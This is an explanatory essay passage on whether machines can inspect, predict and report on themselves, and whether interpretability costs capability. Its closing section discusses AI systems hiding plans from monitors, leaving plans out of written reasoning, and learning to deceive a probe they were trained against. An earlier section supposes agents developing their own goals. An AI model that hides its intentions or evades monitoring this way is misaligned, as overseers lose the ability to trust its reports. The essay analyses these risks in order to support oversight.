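Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects them. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer independently varying parts than the whole system, so different states of the whole can leave the observer in the same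 state.

These arguments rule out a description that is complete, current and guaranteed to work for every state. A description that gives up one of these conditions may still be possible. If most of a machine's memory is blank, a compressed copy may fit in the rest. An engineer can pause a software agent and save its entire memory to a separate disk, though the copy omits the disk itself and becomes outdated when the agent resumes. A machine can also read any part of its memory in place, as Smith's debugger reads stack frames, even though it cannot hold a second copy of the whole.

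A useful report needs very little of this information. The car needs only two bits to tell the passenger whether the cause was a shadow, a van or a sensor fault, while a single layer with 4,000 activations of 16 bits each contains 64,000 bits. Breuer's theorem implies that some states will look the same to the car's monitor, but it doesn't imply that a shadow and a sensor fault will. If they do, engineers can connect the monitor to a different part of the system.

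In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) considers another obstacle, that measuring a system changes it. In classical physics the change can in principle be arbitrarily small, but quantum physics sets a minimum. An ordinary computer can read a bit without changing it, but storing the result changes another bit, so a record of the whole memory would be out of date as soon as it was written.

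Svozil also gives a result in the other direction. A program can output a complete description of itself. The trick is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy, as in this sentence:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction reproduces the whole sentence. This is consistent with the memory argument because the program describes its fixed instructions, not every changing bit of its memory. A complete description of its instructions still does not let a program foresee everything it will do. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Syrakos notes that this limit applies only when the future is unlimited, and that anyone can work out a program's state after a given number of steps by following its instructions.

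### Why a machine cannot always predict itself

A machine cannot completely predict itself in advance by following its instructions step by step, because the prediction would have to include the work of predicting, and the machine would have to run faster than itself. Syrakos illustrates the problem with a computer that, after running for any time *t*, has predicted its own state at 2*t*. That state would include a prediction for 4*t*, which would include one for 8*t*, and so on. The computer would need to hold its entire future in a limited memory, which Syrakos considers possible only if the computer is idle.

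Partial predictions can avoid this problem. A digital clock could calculate what it will display in an hour without counting through every second, because the display follows a simple rule. *VLASH* predicts a robot's position without predicting the network that controls the robot.

Another argument concerns a machine that does the opposite of what it predicts. Syrakos gives a short program that asks for a prediction of its output, "true" or "false", and then outputs the other one. A correct prediction would have to satisfy two equations:

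choice = prediction

choice = not prediction

No value satisfies both. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael gives a similar case, in which someone asks a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer would be wrong, since displaying "no" makes "yes" correct and displaying "yes" makes "no" correct. Yet the question is about an ordinary fact, and Ismael points out that any other computer could answer it truthfully, as could the same computer at another time.

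The argument therefore depends on two premises: the machine announces its choice in advance, and the announcement always reverses that choice. If the machine can keep its real prediction private, it can announce "brake", privately record that it will not brake, and be right. If the announcement does not always reverse the choice, prediction may be easy. For example, a car that commits to a left turn, announces it and then makes it has predicted its own action correctly.

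Philosophers argued about such cases in the 1960s and 1970s. Donald MacKay, a physicist turned brain scientist, defended free will by arguing that even if physical laws fix a person's choice, the choice remains logically undetermined for that person until they make it. Syrakos rejects any such defense, because the machine in these puzzles is completely predictable to anyone who reads its program and does not interfere. On this view, the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict an action while also acting to prove the prediction wrong.

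Useful robots sometimes make their own predictions false by acting on them. Suppose a robot predicts that it will drop a glass, so it calls a person, who picks up the glass instead. The robot should have predicted, "If I carry on alone, I will probably drop the glass." Competence estimates used to decide when a robot should ask for help need this conditional form, and engineers can check them by letting the robot carry on alone in some test runs.

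### A monitor that checks itself

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) argues that no observer can perfectly observe whether its own observations are perfect. An observation is perfect if it gives the right answer in every possible state of the system. A car's monitor, for example, would have to be right even in states where it has failed. Aerts assumes that for each state of an observer there is another that gives the opposite answers. Suppose the observer is in a state where it answers "no" when asked whether it observes perfectly. If that answer is correct, the observer has just made a perfect observation about itself, so it should have answered "yes".

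The proof still allows an observer to be right about many of its own properties with high probability. It also allows a second observer to check the first, although the same question then arises about the second.

A message from the car such as "all monitors working" therefore cannot be the final evidence that the monitors work, because a broken monitor might display it too. Engineers can instead test the monitor on stops with known causes. If it correctly identifies the cause of 990 out of 1,000 stops, the car can store that figure and show it beside each explanation. The passenger would then know how far to trust each explanation, as long as road conditions resembled those in the test.

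## Whether self-inspection costs capability

A car can have both the time and the logical means to report on itself and still lack the report, because its builders feared that a readable car would drive worse. The argument behind this fear runs as follows:

1. A machine needs a large learned model to act on its own in open-ended conditions.
2. Large learned models are opaque.
3. Making such a model readable restricts what it can compute, or uses resources that could have made it more capable.
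4. Therefore, more autonomy means less introspection, and the reverse.

### Large models and opacity

History supports the first premise. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that early AI systems could print a trace of their logical steps but were too brittle for the real world. However, the premise applies more to some parts of a machine than to others. A delivery robot may need a large network to recognise a wet staircase, but not to choose between the stairs and the lift. *Reflections from Actuate 2024*, a note on a robotics conference, points out that engineers can also tell when rain has disrupted perception if it is a separate module. A single network that turns images directly into movements has no boundary between perception and action to inspect.

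The second premise is true of models as they come out of training, but opacity is a matter of degree. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% of what was there. A useful report may need very few features, since a single one identified most of a robot's recoveries from missed grasps.

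### Riegler's paradox of autonomy

Riegler argues in *The paradox of autonomy* that machines will become more alien to us as they become more independent. A robotic lawnmower has what Riegler calls subgoal autonomy. It finds its own way to cut the grass, but its owner set that goal. A machine with emerging autonomy would develop its own goals. Service robots need more and more autonomy because they work among unpredictable people. If that autonomy became the emerging kind, instructions would trigger changes in the robot without determining what those changes were, and engineers would have built a robot independent enough for the job but no longer willing to do it.

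Riegler argues that people would not understand such a machine, first because it has a different kind of body and shares no evolutionary history with us. The second reason is that designers judge a machine by its output, such as short grass, whereas an animal acts to control its input, as when it drinks to stop being thirsty. An observer who sees only behaviour has to guess what produced it, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. A box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four outputs has 16 combinations of input and state. Each combination could lead to any of the four outputs, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible boxes.

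That calculation assumes that nobody can look inside the system. Engineers can read every activation in a neural network, change one and see what happens, so they don't have to work from behaviour alone. Language models also learned from human writing, which probably makes their concepts less foreign than Riegler expected.

The argument about goals is harder to answer. If the billing agent developed a goal of its own, readable activations might reveal the goal but wouldn't make the agent follow instructions. Riegler suggests that people might domesticate such machines as they did horses, but notes that this worked for only 14 of 148 mammal species. Riders also manage horses that can't explain themselves, so control doesn't necessarily depend on explanation.

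### DARPA's curve and Rudin's reply

The third premise is the most disputed. In 2016, DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI with a graph of performance against explainability. Deep learning had the highest performance and the lowest explainability. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, had the lowest performance and the highest explainability. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements.

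DARPA funded three ways around the curve: training deep networks to learn more explainable features, building models with a readable structure, and inferring a simpler model from the behaviour of an opaque one. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, describes its core goal as making advanced models usable without sacrificing their performance.

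The best-known criticism of the curve is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and points out that DARPA's graph has no data or units. The graph also seems to compare methods on one fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally examine their results, correct the data and try again.

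Rudin saw the benefit of interpretability in a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, which improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

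Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; and
- anyone with more than three.

An algorithm found these rules by minimising a combination of errors and length:

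error rate + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such models. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it almost equally well. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. This makes accurate, readable models plausible in many fields, but it doesn't guarantee one in any particular case. Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computation and expert work.

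### From tables to cameras and language

Rudin's strongest cases use tables in which every column already has a clear meaning. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, accepts that complex models may have no advantage on such data, but says that a trade-off can appear when the task is complex and the data are varied and plentiful. Driving from camera images is one such task. The brightness of one pixel has no meaning comparable to "number of previous offences", so a network must first turn pixels into meaningful quantities, and people can't read that step.

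For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare the input with prototypes, such as the head of a particular species of bird. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. But they make the comparison near the end, after many ordinary layers that are no easier to interpret than before.

CW-Net is an intermediate case because its planner starts from symbols rather than pixels. Its driving scores barely changed, but Kenny and colleagues did not change the opaque encoders before the concept layer. Rudin's findings therefore apply best to the last step of a decision. The grid project's other lesson also applies, because CW-Net's low cyclist score gave the driver a reason to doubt a planner whose car had always stopped safely.

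A list of three rules couldn't run the billing job. A language agent needs a large model for that work, so the question is whether such a model can itself be readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five design principles for readable models, including aligning their internal parts with human concepts. Researchers have measured how much some of these designs reduce a model's capability.

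### Measured costs in language models

The most thorough approach is to simplify the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of each network, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

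One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a quotation ends with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and a later component copies the type to the end. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An operator could use this kind of knowledge to predict failures.

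Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of equal capability. Interpreting each circuit by hand also took a researcher about a day. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that sparse models are still difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a compromise by Drori, who recovered some of the lost capability by attaching an ordinary output layer to a sparse core.

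A much less expensive design adds one readable layer near the end. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in this way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that the model's score for each possible word is an exact sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The model has more than 33,000 labelled concepts and about three times as many unlabelled ones, which it developed in training. Together, they account for about 88% of the size of the scores. The labelled concepts alone, which a person could read without further work, must account for less. The sum also leaves out how earlier layers activated each concept.

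The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's weights, and its share would fall below 1% in the largest models. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and report a small loss of capability that stayed constant with scale. That result needs some caution because Guide Labs was testing its own design. The concept layer also held about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, which made them perform unusually poorly and exaggerated the improvement with size.

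Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This is good evidence against a large penalty, though the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the concept layer. Tests of the remainder in the formula gave evidence for a penalty. Removing the remainder forced every prediction through the concepts, which reduced capability so much that the developers kept it.

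Written reasoning also costs money, so developers can save by making it shorter. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, its score for complete and understandable reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained it to write reasoning that gave more information about its answer, which recovered 56% of the lost readability while keeping 80% of the savings. On competition mathematics, the same training recovered only 24% and kept 73%. An AI judge scored how the reasoning read, so the scores don't show whether the reasoning caused the answers.

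### Four costs that people confuse

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) says that "explanations are not free" because they take human time and computing resources and can reduce accuracy. For a machine that acts in real time, they also add delay. People often group all four under "the cost of interpretability", although each affects autonomy differently.

Self-inspection makes a machine worse at its task if it reduces accuracy. Delay also makes it worse, but only if the machine has to wait for the explanation, so a car that brakes before generating an explanation is not slowed down. Engineering effort makes the machine more expensive but no less capable. Rudin argues that this effort is worthwhile when a flawed decision would cost more than the analysts' time.

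Computing power matters because developers have limited budgets. Madsen and colleagues estimated how an ordinary language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls with training computation:

loss ∝ computation^(−0.06)

If readability took 4% of the budget, the loss would be about 0.2% higher, which would be hard to notice. A hundredfold inefficiency would take 99% of the budget and make the loss about 32% higher, putting a developer far behind its competitors.

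Developers can sometimes make a model easier to monitor by using more computation instead of giving up capability. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's capability while being easier to monitor. The paper calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". A billing agent could easily take the extra time to reason, but a car might not have it. The extra computation can be worthwhile, since OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

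Tools that read a trained model from outside need not affect its accuracy, and the resources they need are shrinking. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of weights that one family of these tools has to learn by up to 98.4%.

### The designs compared

The figures below come from different machines and tests, so they indicate strengths and weaknesses without ranking the designs.

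| Design | What it reveals | How far to trust it | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit beliefs and goals | Recorded beliefs, goals and choices | Faithful for recorded decisions, silent about learned perception | A quick look-up | Programmers write the plans |
| Failure detector on a robot arm | Risk of failure, rarely the cause | Ranked failures above successes 86.8% of the time on familiar tasks, 64.2% on new ones | Under 1 ms a step | Labelled runs for each policy |
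| Probe | One property chosen in advance | Shows that information is present, not that the network uses it | Under a millionth of the work of one token | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Patterns that people or rules name | 12 of 14 movement features moved OpenVLA's arm as named | About 2% of the work of one token, per layer | Many recordings, and naming the features |
| Verbalizer | Sentences about activations | Themes are more reliable than details, some of which it invents | About 5 seconds | About 500 times the work of one token |
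| CW-Net's concept layer | Scores for chosen concepts | The planner uses only these scores, but 23% of the concept flags were correct | Live | Labelled scenes; driving scores changed by under 1% |
| Steerling's concept layer | Concepts behind each word | An exact sum, but partly unlabelled and only for the last step | Live | 4% of weights, and labels for over a trillion tokens |
| Weight-sparse network | Complete circuits for simple tasks | Removing the circuit ruins the task; removing the rest doesn't | About a day's study per circuit | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
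| Written reasoning | Plans and reasons in words | Steers the action in some scenes and not in others | Cuts a robot from over 3.5 decisions a second to about 1 | Delay |
| Direct self-report | That something is unusual, sometimes what | Claude detected and named about 20% of injected concepts | As long as a short answer takes | Tests with known causes |

The loss of capability rises steeply with how much of the network people want to read. The third premise is therefore well supported if the whole network must be readable, but weak if only the last step must be or if an outside reader does the inspecting. The conclusion that autonomy and introspection must trade off would follow only if a useful report required the whole network to be readable. A report that tells a passenger whether a shadow or a sensor fault caused the braking doesn't require that.

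### Whether autonomy needs introspection

An opposing argument is that a machine can't be very autonomous without introspection, because people have to watch any machine that can't detect its own errors. This need for supervision limits how long the machine can work alone, which Olsen and Goodrich measure as neglect tolerance.

Suppose a warehouse robot does 100 jobs a day and fails at five, and checking a job takes a person one minute. If the robot can't detect failures, somebody has to check every job, which takes 100 minutes. A detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes would raise an average of 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones a day. Checking only the flagged jobs would take 14 minutes, and one failure in every 200 jobs would go unnoticed. The robot would need far less supervision even though it would fail just as often.

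This works only if the detector is good. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a detector on a real robot, and on unfamiliar tasks it caught about a quarter of failures in time. At that rate, the warehouse robot would miss nearly four of its five daily failures. The argument also supports error detection in general, not just introspection. A camera on the warehouse wall could detect a dropped box just as well, but it couldn't warn anyone that the robot's estimate of its grip was uncertain.

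The argument is much weaker for explaining reasons to people. A robot can notice that it is failing, slow down and try again without telling anyone why. People also act independently, even though Nisbett and Wilson found that they often give the wrong reasons for their choices.

Unlike self-monitoring, explaining also requires a model of the listener. Sakai and Nagai point out that a team responding to a disaster may have no time for explanations. They describe one alternative, in which the robot chooses actions that people would expect, so that nobody needs to ask.

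A machine's ability to explain its decisions matters more when people decide how much freedom it gets. Amodei notes that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, which keeps opaque models out of that work. In the terms of Bradshaw and colleagues, such a model may be self-sufficient enough for the job but is denied self-direction because it is opaque. In this kind of work, a slightly less accurate model that people can interpret could end up with more autonomy than an opaque one.

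### Self-knowledge and deception

Better self-knowledge might also help a machine deceive people. If a system could detect its own intentions and predict which of them would show, it could hide a plan more effectively from whoever was monitoring it. Its self-reports would then be least reliable when they mattered most. Amodei compares looking for deception in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable.

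One reply is that current models have little of the control this would require. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* calls this limitation reassuring for safety, because monitors depend on what agents write as they work. The limitation may become less reassuring as models get better at reasoning without words, since a model could then leave a plan out of its text because it didn't need to write it down.

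A stronger reply is that deception doesn't depend on introspection. A system could learn to give misleading answers because training rewarded them, without representing its own intentions. Preventing self-knowledge would therefore not prevent deception. It would also remove honest warnings, such as an agent's report that something was pushing it towards deleting tables.

Engineers can also check self-reports against readings that the system doesn't write. In the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the model's middle layers carried a clear signal of an injected concept even when it answered that there was none. This check is useful only while the readings remain independent. If developers trained the billing agent to avoid triggering a deception probe, it might learn to deceive in ways the probe couldn't detect.
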